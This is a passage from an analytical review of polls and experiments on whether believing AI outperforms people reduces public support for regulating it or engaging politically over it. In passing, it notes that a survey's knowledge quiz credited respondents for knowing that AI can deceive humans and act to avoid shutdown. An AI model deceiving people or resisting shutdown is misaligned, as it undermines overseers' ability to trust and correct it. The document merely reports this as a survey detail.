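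Trends are much less informative about belief in AI superiority, because that belief has hardly changed. Since 2023, Gallup and Bentley University have asked whether AI does particular tasks better than people, worse or about as well. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share saying "worse" has fallen by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those people moved to "about as well". The share saying "better" rose for only one task, helping students with homework or studying, from 26 to 29 per cent. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) similarly finds that attitudes to AI across 32 countries have moved little since 2023, although the technology has changed quickly.

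In YouGov's April poll, 47 per cent of people thought AI was already better than professionals at translating, 34 per cent at creating software, 22 per cent at diagnosing medical conditions and 10 per cent at judging court cases. For a decade from now, the last two figures rose only to 31 and 13 per cent. So AI has become much more capable without most people coming to believe that it outperforms professionals. Steady support for regulation shows that progress in AI has not itself made people less willing to accept rules, but it can't show what would happen if many more people believed AI was superior.

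### Do people who expect more from AI want less control?

A better test compares people within the same survey, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* does for the first of its two 2026 surveys. Among people who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the United States over the next decade, 83 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate it. The figure was 57 per cent among those who expected equal good and harm, and 43 per cent among those who expected a very positive impact.

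Support for more regulation is highest among the people most pessimistic about AI, whereas it should be lower among them if dread of AI usually led to fatalism, and fatalism to indifference to rules. Enthusiasts are the least likely to want more regulation, and 53 per cent of them thought the current amount was about right. They made up only 7 per cent of the sample, or about 90 people, so their figures are rough. A pessimist may still think people can do something about AI, so these results are better evidence about fear of AI than about powerlessness.

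The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey comes closest to addressing superiority. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so the survey's descriptions of AI deserve a close look. Its polling firm questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Before answering, they read descriptions of "expert-level AI", which would match skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best humans at nearly all mental work. The descriptions mention both benefits and risks, but the one for superhuman AI adds that many researchers think it could follow within months or weeks of expert-level AI, which might alarm some respondents.

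The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 12 per cent opposed it. That is close to YouGov's 75 per cent for more regulation, so the sponsor's involvement may not have changed the headline result much. Fifty-seven per cent thought that companies should never develop expert-level AI, or should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, and 64 per cent thought the same about superhuman AI. The share choosing "never" was 17 per cent for expert-level AI and 30 per cent for superhuman AI.

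The same people therefore wanted more caution about an AI that surpasses humans than about one that equals them, as the rival view predicts. But they were thinking about systems that no company had yet built, and people may find it easier to imagine stopping those. Someone who believes that superhuman AI already exists might react differently.

Most respondents also expected companies to build these systems. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, reports that 75 per cent expected expert-level AI and 67 per cent expected superhuman AI. Since 73 per cent supported heavy regulation, at least 48 per cent must have both expected expert-level AI and wanted it heavily regulated. The firm describes this as wanting regulation despite "perceived inevitability", but people can expect companies to build something without believing it is inevitable.

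The firm also used 16 questions to test how well people knew what current AI can and can't do. High scorers were more certain that advanced AI was coming and more cautious about it.

| | High scorers (24% of sample) | Moderate scorers (61%) | Low scorers (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect companies to develop expert-level AI | 86% | 74% | 59% |
| Want expert-level AI never developed, or only once proven safe | 71% | 58% | 45% |
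| Expect companies to develop superhuman AI | 77% | 66% | 54% |
| Want superhuman AI never developed, or only once proven safe | 72% | 64% | 49% |

This is the opposite of what the claim predicts, but the score is an awkward measure of belief in AI's power. People gained points for knowing that AI can deceive humans and take steps to avoid being shut down, so high scorers were partly people who had heard alarming things about it. They also gained points for knowing that AI can't run a successful company. Other measures of familiarity give the opposite result. Unrestricted development was supported by 46 per cent of people who called their own knowledge advanced or expert and 39 per cent of daily users. The self-described experts were more likely than average to think that something would prevent superhuman AI (36 per cent against 23 per cent). So at least in this group, openness to unrestricted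 development does not seem to come from a belief that nothing can stop AI.

### Four beliefs about who gains and who loses

If believing that AI is superior makes people less willing to govern it, the effect might appear among those who expect AI to replace workers. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 6,056 people in the United States and Canada in November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. Participants watched a short video about ChatGPT and read about a company that had adopted generative AI. They then predicted what would happen to the company's profits, the demand for its products, and their quality and price. They also predicted what would happen to workers' skills, pay and jobs, and to inequality.

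Borwein and colleagues sorted the 5,027 people with complete data into four groups by their patterns of answers, using a statistical method called latent class analysis. Researchers using this method choose the number of groups, partly by how well each solution fits the data and partly by whether the groups make sense.

| Group | Share | What they expect from AI | Policies they favour |
|---|---|---|---|
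| Substituters | 37.5% | Firms profit, but AI replaces workers' skills, cuts jobs and pay, raises prices and lowers quality | More likely than Complementers to choose regulating and taxing AI, and reducing immigration |
| Complementers | 33.5% | AI improves workers' skills, product quality and profits, though hiring falls and prices rise | More likely than Substituters to choose education, retraining and, unexpectedly, trade restrictions |
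| Uncertains | 17% | They don't know | Less likely than Complementers to choose trade restrictions |
| Skeptics | 12% | AI makes little difference to anything | Least support for most policies, with exceptions such as reducing immigration |

Regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular policies across the groups. The Substituters, who expect AI to take over people's skills, chose regulation more often than the Complementers, which suggests that expecting replacement does not make people less willing to regulate AI. The Skeptics also fit quite well with the rival view that people support regulation more when they expect AI to change more, since they think AI will change little and so have little reason to restrain it.

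But Substituters don't necessarily believe AI is superior, since they tend to think it makes products worse. Complementers think more highly of AI's work and were less likely to choose regulation.

The limit on choices also makes this gap hard to interpret. Participants could pick up to three policies from a list of ten, so their answers show priorities and can't show that anyone opposed regulation. A Complementer who chose retraining, education and a basic income had no choices left for regulation, even if she supported it.

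### Risk, trust and values

Older surveys help separate fear of AI from admiration for it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, which uses data from 2023, finds that people who saw more risk in AI and people who trusted the government more were more likely to support both slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. People who trusted AI companies, or AI itself, were less likely to support restrictions.

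Of these surveys' findings, the one on trust in AI comes closest to supporting the claim. People who believe AI is superior probably trust it more, and that contentment could make them less keen on rules. The finding on trust in government fits the idea of fatalism a little. People who think the government is incompetent or corrupt may see no point in asking it to regulate AI, but they may also just dislike government, whatever they think about AI.

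O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021, well before ChatGPT. To study deeper values, they measured individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology. They also asked respondents whether AI would benefit them and society, and whether they supported using AI, managing it carefully and having the government regulate it.

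The researchers analysed the answers with a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions. They decided in advance that values affect both perceived benefit and support for rules, and that perceived benefit also affects support for rules. The model then estimated how strong each link is.

People who saw more benefit in AI were much more willing to see it used, but their support for government regulation depended little on perceived benefit and much more on their cultural values. The full model accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in that support. Removing the links from perceived benefit lowered the figure to 19 per cent, while removing the links from cultural values lowered it to 8 per cent.

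The researchers' second sample, 425 students finishing a graduate course in AI, points the same way. Most of the students already worked in computing. On a five-point scale, they rated AI's benefit to themselves about a point higher than the public did. Yet their average support for government regulation was almost identical to the public's, and they favoured careful management more strongly than the public did.

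The study doesn't measure fatalism, the value that matters most here. Fatalism is one of the basic outlooks in the cultural theory behind the study, but the standard survey scales for individualism and egalitarianism don't cover it, as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge. One of their items comes close, mentioning that technology has become "dangerous and unmanageable". But they combined it with three others, including one about companies putting profit first, so the published results don't separate out people who think technology is out of control.

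### What a survey at one moment cannot show

All these comparisons are correlations, and causation may run in the opposite direction. A trade unionist who already wants strict rules may read a lot about AI's dangers and so come to see it as powerful. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues point out that models with different causal assumptions can fit the same data equally well, so their model's good fit doesn't show that its assumptions are right.

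A third factor may also produce both the belief and the wish for rules. The high scorers in the Future of Life Institute's survey were better educated and better off than the low scorers. In Britain, digital skills and income were better predictors than politics of whether people wanted regulation. Education could teach people what AI can do and make them more comfortable with regulation, without either attitude affecting the other.

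Party loyalty is another possible shared cause. In polling for *The Economist* between 29 May and 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By early October the gap had grown from 5 points to 23, though the October poll covered only registered voters. In September, President Trump had rejected calls to slow AI down, and Hendrix notes that Democrats were attacking him over regulation in the midterm campaign. Partisans who adopt their leaders' views may change what they say about both AI's dangers and the need for rules. The resulting correlation would be weak evidence of how one belief affects the other.

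Party loyalty doesn't fully explain views on regulation, however. According to Rutgers, confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats between late 2024 and August 2026, and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans. Yet in the 2026 survey, 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Many Republicans must therefore have confidence in AI and still want it strictly regulated.

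People can also tell a pollster that AI needs rules without giving anything up. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last of 13 issues when the pollsters asked the same voters what they cared about. The poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician who has fought the AI industry, so its sponsor had no obvious reason to want AI to rank last.

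Some poll questions get so much agreement that they can show little difference between groups. In a memo on AI polling, Public Citizen (2026), an American campaign group, cites a finding that 97 per cent of Americans think AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Even if fatalists made up a fifth of the public and accounted for everyone who disagreed, 85 per cent of them would still have agreed. YouGov's question is more useful because it separates the 48 per cent who want "much more" regulation from the 27 per cent who want "somewhat more", so weaker enthusiasm could show up as a shift from the first answer to the second.

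Conversely, a steady total does not rule out an effect. In a hypothetical population, 20 per cent are fatalists. Seventy per cent of them back stricter rules, compared with 82.5 per cent of everyone else, so total support is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 82.5, or 80 per cent. If a campaign restored the fatalists' confidence and closed the gap, total support would rise by only 2.5 points, to 82.5 per cent. If the share of fatalists doubled to 40 per cent instead, total support would fall to 77.5 per cent.

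Annenberg's comparison of its two surveys could easily miss a change of that size, since its margin of error is more than four points. Fatalism could therefore have spread considerably in 2026 without a detectable change in the polls. But the effect on total support would be small, since in this example more than three-quarters of people would still favour stricter rules even if fatalism doubled. The 12.5-point gap between fatalists and everyone else would be much easier to detect. A single survey of about 1,300 people would probably be enough if it included a question to identify the fatalists.

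## Experiments on support for regulation

Polls can't show whether beliefs about AI change people's support for regulation, so some researchers have tried to change those beliefs. Most have used framing experiments, in which randomly assigned groups see different descriptions of the same subject and then answer the same questions. Bad news about AI makes people want somewhat more regulation. Good news has a weaker effect, or one too small to detect. People who try ChatGPT, however, become clearly less supportive of limits. None of the experiments changes the belief that AI is superior without also changing how good or bad AI seems.

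### Good news and bad news

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested how news about AI's environmental effects changes opinion among 2,142 American adults. Some read that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 per cent by 2050, and by 40 per cent if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. A comparison group of 426 people read nothing. The texts credited either a scientist or a news report, and the choice of source made little difference. Participants then answered on scales from −100 to 100.

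| Question | Average with no text | Change after good news | Change after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI's impact on the environment be positive? | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental regulation? | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Should government subsidise AI-controlled heating and cooling? | 6.7 | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The changes in support for regulation are small, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Brodeur and colleagues predicted the direction of each change in advance, so they used one-sided tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction. On these tests, the rise after bad news is statistically significant (p = 0.027), but the fall after good news is not (p = 0.069). The claim in their abstract that good news lowered support for regulation is therefore slightly stronger than the evidence. However, the gap of nearly ten points between the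 two groups is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Support for regulation moved only about a fifth as much as the belief about AI's environmental impact, in both directions. We would expect the effect to weaken in this way along the chain from belief to withdrawal. Good news increased support for subsidies more than it reduced support for rules, perhaps because both the text and the subsidy question were about energy use in buildings.

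Even if the fall in support after good news is real, it isn't a sign of fatalism. Someone who learns that AI saves energy has less reason to want environmental rules for AI companies, whether or not she thinks such rules would work. The good-news text also described government policy as making AI's benefits much larger, which does not suggest that policy is futile.

Longer texts about AI in general have a similar effect. In a preregistered experiment in May 2024, researchers assigned about 3,000 American adults to read a mock news article on AI's benefits, one on its risks, or a one-sentence definition of AI. Both articles were a little over 400 words long and covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how important it was for the federal government to regulate AI's development. The article on risks raised the average rating by 0.21 points,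 while the article on benefits did not significantly lower it.

The benefits article may have been less persuasive than the risks article. It moved people's expectations of AI's impact by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, half as much as the risks article. If support for regulation changes in proportion to those expectations, the benefits article should have lowered it by only about 0.1 points, which is probably too small to detect in an experiment of this size. The researchers also dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The comparison group had no article to read, so more careless respondents may have remained in it.

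A larger study, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), also found that negative messages had the bigger effect. A pessimistic political statement about AI and automation raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 percentage points, while an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

Good news about AI may reduce support for regulating it by increasing trust in it. In one of two German experiments reported in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, 862 people read a news-style article about AI, and those who read about its progress trusted AI more than those who read about its risks. In American survey data, people who trust AI are less likely to support restrictions on it. But the German experiment tested only the effect on trust, so it doesn't show whether good news reduces support for regulation.

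### Trying ChatGPT at work tasks

The clearest fall in support for limits on AI comes from an experiment in which people used it. For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age adults in Britain who already had ChatGPT accounts. In July 2023 the participants did three short tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a complicated passage. The researchers encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

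Participants encouraged to use ChatGPT were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to agree that AI poses a serious threat to humanity and that the government should limit the use of some forms of it. They were also 5 to 8 points more likely to think that AI would benefit people like them and that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. They were no more worried about losing their jobs.

This is the best experimental evidence that contact with a capable AI can make people less willing to regulate it. However, participants seem to have become more content rather than more despairing. They felt less threatened and expected to gain from AI. They also became more supportive of government training for people who want to upgrade their skills, which would be odd if they had decided that government could do nothing about AI's effects. The result also fits the rival view that perceived threat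 drives support for rules, since perceived threat and support for limits fell together.

We also don't know whether participants came to think ChatGPT was better than they were. The vast majority of those who used it rated it useful, but people can find a tool useful and still think they could do the job better themselves. Haslberger and colleagues designed the tasks so that a person could answer them perfectly without AI. An office worker who saw ChatGPT tidy up her email might have been reassured that it was only a handy assistant.

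The researchers had predicted the opposite, that using AI would make people more negative about it. Their explanation is that people expect to gain from AI themselves but worry about others. They did not preregister this explanation, and developed it partly in response to the possibility that generative AI differs from earlier automation. Reactions may also have changed since 2023, when these tools were new to most workplaces. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government*, people may see more risk to their own jobs as AI grows more powerful and companies use it more widely. Today's models can do far more than edit emails, so the same experiment might now produce more admiration, more alarm or both.

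### Showing people that AI could do their jobs

Experiments about jobs come closer to testing perceived obsolescence. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) told people how technology would affect either routine, repetitive work or white-collar, cognitive work, and compared them with a placebo group. A placebo text is usually about something unrelated, which helps separate the effect of the message from the effect of reading anything at all. Heinrich and Witko expected news about jobs to increase support for regulation, especially among people whose own type of work was affected.

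On average, people responded only modestly. But those who knew more about technology responded strongly to the messages about AI, in the direction Heinrich and Witko had predicted. If understanding AI made people more likely to think it unstoppable and therefore to give up on rules, a warning about jobs should have increased support for regulation less among this group than among others. However, the researchers did not assign knowledge at random, so education or income could explain the stronger response.

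Haslberger and colleagues describe a series of studies by Zhang (2022) in which information about automation changed people's beliefs about its risks but not their policy preferences. They also describe an experiment by Gallego and colleagues (2022) in which information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change, but not for compensating workers. Telling people that machines threaten jobs may therefore make them more willing to restrain the technology.

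Showing people an AI at work may be more convincing than telling them about it. In *What If You See It?*, an unpublished manuscript, Anelli, Colantone and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of large language models performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues, the videos affected support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for traditional redistribution. They don't report the size or direction of the effect, but they discuss it as a study of threats to people's own jobs, so support for restrictions presumably rose.

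Of these experiments, this one probably comes closest to changing belief in AI superiority, because a worker can compare the model's performance directly with her own. But she also learns that her job may be at risk. If she then supports regulation, it may be because AI impresses her or because it threatens her income. A retired bookkeeper might be just as impressed by the video but has no job to protect, so comparing retired and working people would help separate the two reasons.

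Two registered trials also vary what people think AI will do to workers. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, participants watch videos that present AI as either a substitute for or a complement to workers, then answer questions about AI regulation and other subjects. *Perceptions on AI in the Italian labor market* compares groups given one of three descriptions of AI, including one about AI replacing human tasks, with a group given no information. If the substitute and complement videos show equally capable AI, comparing them will show how much the expected consequences for workers affect support for regulation, but not how beliefs about AI's abilities affect it.

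### Warnings of extinction

Extinction warnings usually describe an AI that has escaped human control, so they might lead people either to strongly support rules or to see them as hopeless. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, most American and 1,500 British. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening passage, about either AI's threat to human existence, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A comparison group saw no headlines.

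The brief extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The main question of the research was whether the headlines made people less worried about immediate harms, and they did not do so consistently. But people can think AI is dangerous without thinking it is superior.

In their second experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and how powerful people thought AI was. Those two measures are nearly enough to test the claim, but they do not report the results for either in the main text of their article. Their data are public, so other researchers could check whether the headlines that made AI seem more powerful also changed support for those policies.

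An earlier American experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), tested a one-sentence warning that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Another group read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Fifty-five per cent of those who read the warning supported developing AI, compared with 59 per cent of those who read the hopeful sentence and 58 per cent of those who read neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. A single sentence is a weak treatment, and most people have heard such warnings before, but support fell slightly among those who read it, so readers did not respond to the thought of human extinction by giving in to the technology.

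*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) also compared messages about extinction with messages about nearer harms, but its aim was to find out which ones mobilise people.

### Impressive and good, or impressive and dangerous

Impressive AI seems to reduce support for regulation when people see it as good and increase support when they see it as dangerous. ChatGPT users in Britain saw AI do useful work, and fewer of them wanted limits. In some of the studies, people who learned that technology threatened jobs wanted more restraint. If both patterns hold, a message that only made AI look more capable could raise or lower support, depending on whether readers expected to gain or lose.

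But these experiments don't show that AI's power contributes to either effect. The text about Google searches described AI as a drain on the electricity supply and didn't mention its intelligence, yet it increased support for regulation. The mock article on risks warned of serious errors, while the one on benefits promised more accurate diagnoses, so the article that made AI look worse for society also made it look less competent. Its readers became more supportive of regulation, but we can't tell how much of the increase came from the harm and how much from the incompetence.

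None of these experiments separates belief in AI superiority from beliefs about benefit and harm, or varies only how soon AI is expected to match humans. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in seven countries that found strong support for regulation, but the experiment varied the proposed rules, not what people believed about AI.

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, everyone read about both expert-level and superhuman AI. A pollster could easily turn it into a partial test of whether believing AI is superior reduces support for regulation by giving each person only one of the two descriptions, chosen at random, and keeping the stated benefits and risks identical. Any difference in support for rules would then come from how capable the AI was said to be, or from what people inferred from that. People might well infer that a more capable AI is more dangerous, so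 the experiment would also need to vary the stated harm.

### An experiment that would isolate superiority

Researchers could separate the two beliefs by varying the AI's capability and its consequences independently. The benefit or harm should not depend on how well the AI performs, because otherwise a text describing a more accurate AI would also describe a more beneficial one. In the design below, everyone except a comparison group reads about a fictional hospital that uses AI to read scans. The percentages are invented and show what share of each group might support strict regulation of AI.

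| | "Since the hospital adopted the AI, waiting times have fallen." | "Since the hospital adopted the AI, patients' records have leaked." |
|---|---|---|
| "The AI reads scans more accurately than specialists do." | 60% | 80% |
| "The AI reads scans less accurately than specialists do." | 65% | 75% |

In this example, greater accuracy lowers support by 5 points when the AI brings a benefit and raises it by 5 points when it brings a harm. The average effect is zero, so a researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that superiority doesn't matter. A researcher who compared only the accurate, beneficial AI with the inaccurate, harmful one, roughly as the mock articles did, would find a gap of 15 points. She might attribute this gap to belief in AI superiority, although accuracy alone lowers support by at most 5 points.

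The comparison group would read about a hospital without AI. If 70 per cent of that group supported strict regulation, the researchers could tell that the texts about shorter waits had lowered support and the texts about leaks had raised it. Without such a group, they would know only that the two kinds of text had different effects.

The researchers would also need to measure collective efficacy and perceived threat. If greater accuracy lowered both support for regulation and collective efficacy, that would be evidence of fatalism. If it lowered support and perceived threat but not collective efficacy, contentment would be the better explanation.

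The researchers should also measure belief in AI superiority. If the accuracy sentence doesn't change that belief, the experiment can't test the belief's effects. One sentence about scans may not be enough, since a reader can accept that AI is better at radiology without believing it is better at other work. Using several occupations would make the test broader and show whether the results are specific to hospitals.

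The experiment would need about 1,500 people per group, or 7,500 for the four texts and the comparison group, to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference within each column. That is quite feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that for their three experiments.

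## Experiments on political engagement

Signing a petition, attending a meeting or voting on a ballot measure takes more effort than telling a pollster that AI needs rules. Two large studies from 2026 tested whether messages about AI and jobs change people's willingness to act, with conflicting results. In one, people who read that AI would destroy jobs were less willing to take part in politics over AI than people who read that it would create them. In the other, a gloomy speech about AI and jobs had no clear effect on willingness to sign a petition, while a hopeful speech reduced it. Neither study varied how capable people thought AI was. Outside the experiments, American voters showed few signs of giving up on political action in 2026, at least over data centres.

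### Jobs lost or jobs gained

Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, began with survey answers from 37,079 people in 38 European countries. The answers date from April and May 2021 (Tognetti, 2026, *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy*), before ChatGPT appeared. The average score was 3.16 on a five-point scale, where higher scores meant that AI replaces jobs rather than creating them (ScienceBlog, *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*). That is only slightly on the replacement side of the neutral midpoint of 3.

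People who thought AI replaces jobs were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology. The researchers controlled for attitudes to technology, political views and social background, but people who have already lost faith in politics may also expect AI to turn out badly.

The researchers therefore ran two preregistered experiments with nationally representative samples of 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Participants read about a future in which AI either eliminates more jobs than it creates or creates more than it eliminates. Those who read about job losses reported a greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. An earlier preprint of the paper reported the same pattern among 400 Americans, so the result seems unlikely to be due to chance.

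The size of the effect is harder to judge. ScienceBlog calls it "very large" but gives no figure and doesn't make clear whether the description covers both outcomes. Statistical significance is little help here, because even an effect that is small by the usual conventions could be significant. With about 600 people in each group, a difference of just over a tenth of a standard deviation would be enough, and with 400 people in total, about a fifth would be.

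These experiments test the claim about withdrawal more directly than most, because the researchers measured political engagement and found it lower in the group given the gloomier message. But people can engage with AI politically without trying to control it. Someone who has just read that AI will create jobs may be keen to discuss AI policy because AI sounds promising, and may then argue for fewer rules. That person would be recorded as more engaged, despite having become less interested in restraining AI.

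The researchers also did not examine the psychological mechanisms that made people less willing, according to *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, a press release from the University of Vienna, where two of them are based. Participants may have become fatalistic, concluding that nobody can change what AI does to jobs. They may instead have lost confidence in government, which would fit the fall in trust, or not have wanted to think about an unpleasant subject. Measuring collective efficacy would help distinguish these explanations.

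In LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026), a release from his university in Munich, Granulo suggests telling people that AI's future is not predetermined and that democratic choices can shape it. This remedy depends on something like the first explanation being true. It may be good advice, but the experiments did not test it, because their two scenarios differed in how many jobs AI would leave, not in how much choice people would have.

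### Why two messages are not enough

The abstract describes one group for each scenario and no neutral group, so the experiments can't show which message changed people's minds. Suppose willingness to engage averages 40 on a 100-point scale among people who read about job losses and 50 among people who read about job creation. The table shows four possible scores for a neutral group and what each would mean.

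| Average in a neutral group | Effect of reading about job losses | Effect of reading about job creation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Lowers willingness by 10 | None |
| 45 | Lowers it by 5 | Raises it by 5 |
| 40 | None | Raises it by 10 |
| 55 | Lowers it by 15 | Lowers it by 5 |

The gap between the two messages is ten points in every row. Only the first row matches the usual summary of the study, that seeing AI as a job killer makes people less willing to engage in politics and seeing it as a job creator makes no difference. In the third row, the job-killer message doesn't reduce willingness, and the whole gap comes from the job-creator message increasing it.

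The third row is quite plausible because many people already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In late 2024, Battiston and colleagues found that 66 per cent of people who had seen no message about AI expected this, while 24 per cent expected AI to increase the number. A text that repeats what readers already think will usually change their minds less than one that contradicts it. If people are already as discouraged as the job-loss text would make them, asking journalists to write less about job losses might achieve little in the short run, although hopeful messages could still help.

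### Three speeches and three petitions

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. They assigned 3,304 of them to a control group that saw no message, and the rest to read one of three short speeches by an invented politician.

In the optimistic speech, the politician predicts higher productivity and new jobs, and promises to promote AI and automation so that the "march of technology" does not stop "because of misplaced fears". In the pessimistic speech, he predicts fewer jobs, lower wages and benefits concentrated among "tech tycoons", and promises policies to protect workers. The balanced speech calls the outcome uncertain and promises both kinds of policy. Readers had to answer questions about the speech correctly before they could continue.

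All participants could then support one of three petitions on Change.org, or none. One called for policies that favour technological change, another for policies that protect workers from it, and the third for a balance of the two. In the American version, the researchers told participants they would send the petitions to the president and every member of Congress.

In the control group, 45 per cent said they were willing to sign one of the petitions. The table shows how each speech changed that share, in percentage points.

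| | Control group | After the optimistic speech | After the balanced speech | After the pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to sign any petition | 45% | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 |
| Petition to promote AI and automation | 12% | −1.3 | −3.4 | −0.9 |
| Balanced petition | 16% | +0.6 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Petition to protect workers | 17% | −2.3 | −1.4 | +0.9 |

Four of these changes are statistically significant: the two falls in overall willingness, the 3.4-point fall for the petition to promote AI, and the 2.3-point fall for the petition to protect workers. The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points but did not significantly change people's willingness to sign any petition.

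The experiment detected no effect, and its sample was large enough to make that result informative. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of the pessimistic speech runs from a fall in willingness of about 1.7 points to a rise of about 3.3. Hearing a politician predict job losses could therefore have discouraged a few people from signing, but almost certainly not many.

The falls in willingness to sign a petition after the other two speeches differ in what they mean for control of AI. After the optimistic speech, most of the lost support came from the petition to protect workers, so people did become less willing to ask for restraint. After the balanced speech, nearly all of it came from the petition to promote AI, while the share willing to sign either of the other two petitions, both of which call for protecting workers, hardly changed. The headline figure of 3.5 points for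 "demobilisation" therefore mostly reflects people on the pro-AI side dropping out.

In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, people were 3.8 points more willing to sign after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one. Comparison with the control group shows that most of this gap came from the optimistic speech making people less willing. Without a control group, the researchers could have been misled into concluding that pessimism mobilises people.

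But the control group read nothing and answered no questions about a speech. Having to read a political speech and pass a test on it may make people less willing to do more politics, whatever the speech says. The pessimistic speech came with the same test and did not reduce willingness, so fatigue is unlikely to explain the result on its own. However, fatigue could have hidden a small rise in willingness after that speech. A placebo speech on another subject would have controlled for this fatigue.

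The effects look about twice as large if the analysis leaves out people who made several mistakes in the test. Battiston and colleagues suggest that their main results may therefore understate the power of political messages. However, only people who read a speech took the test, so this analysis compares the careful readers in three groups with everyone in the fourth. Careful people may be less inclined to sign petitions whatever they read. If so, we would expect the figures for all three speeches to shift towards not signing, and they do, by between two and four points, including for the pessimistic speech.

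### Who responded to bad news

Battiston and colleagues used a published index to identify people in occupations where large language models could affect many of the tasks. In this group, the pessimistic speech did not reduce overall willingness to sign, and it raised willingness to sign the petition to protect workers by 2.9 points. If news of job losses makes people give up, the effect should be clearest among these people, because AI threatens their own skills.

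People over 65 responded most strongly. After the pessimistic speech they were 6.7 points more willing to sign a petition, and the share choosing the petition to protect workers rose by 7.7 points. Few of them can have been worried about their own jobs. The researchers looked at a dozen such groups, so chance alone would produce a few significant results, but this one is too strong to dismiss as chance. The pessimistic speech did not significantly reduce willingness to sign in any group.

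The drop in willingness after the other speeches came from people without settled views about AI and jobs. Many of them had answered "I don't know" when asked for their opinion earlier in the survey. A hopeful or even-handed speech may have persuaded them that there was no urgent problem, or that the subject was too complicated for a petition, and neither of these reactions would be fatalism.

The speeches also had no significant effect on how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs to AI or automation within five years. The pessimistic speech made people more concerned about job losses in general, but it doesn't seem to have made them feel more obsolete themselves. A message that did might affect engagement differently.

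### Why the two studies disagree

Granulo and colleagues found that bad news about jobs left people less willing to engage politically than good news did, while the other study found that it left them more willing to sign a petition. The lack of a neutral group in Granulo and colleagues' experiments doesn't explain this conflict, because both studies compared bad news with good news. The petition gap was widest in the United States, at 7.5 points, and Granulo and colleagues also ran an experiment there.

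One likely reason is that the pessimistic speech included a remedy. The politician predicted job losses and then promised to protect workers, so readers learned that government could do something about the threat. By contrast, in the job-loss scenario, as ScienceBlog describes it, AI simply eliminates more jobs than it creates. The promise may have helped readers keep believing that action can work. Researchers could test this by giving some people the pessimistic speech with the promise and others the same speech without it.

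However, a politician's promise to deal with AI might also discourage people from signing a petition by making it seem unnecessary. All three speeches contained such a promise and the control group heard none, so the promise may have reduced willingness to sign in all three groups. In the pessimistic group, alarm about jobs could then have offset the reduction.

The studies also measured different things. Engaging politically with AI could mean attending meetings or following a long debate, and a worried person may not want to spend time on that. Signing a petition is quick and has a stated aim, so the same person might do it gladly, especially when the petition is already on her screen.

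The results suggest that news of job losses is most likely to discourage people when it comes without information about what they could do. This is a guess, because the studies also differ in their samples, dates and wording, but it fits both sets of results better than the idea that bad news about AI puts people off politics in general.

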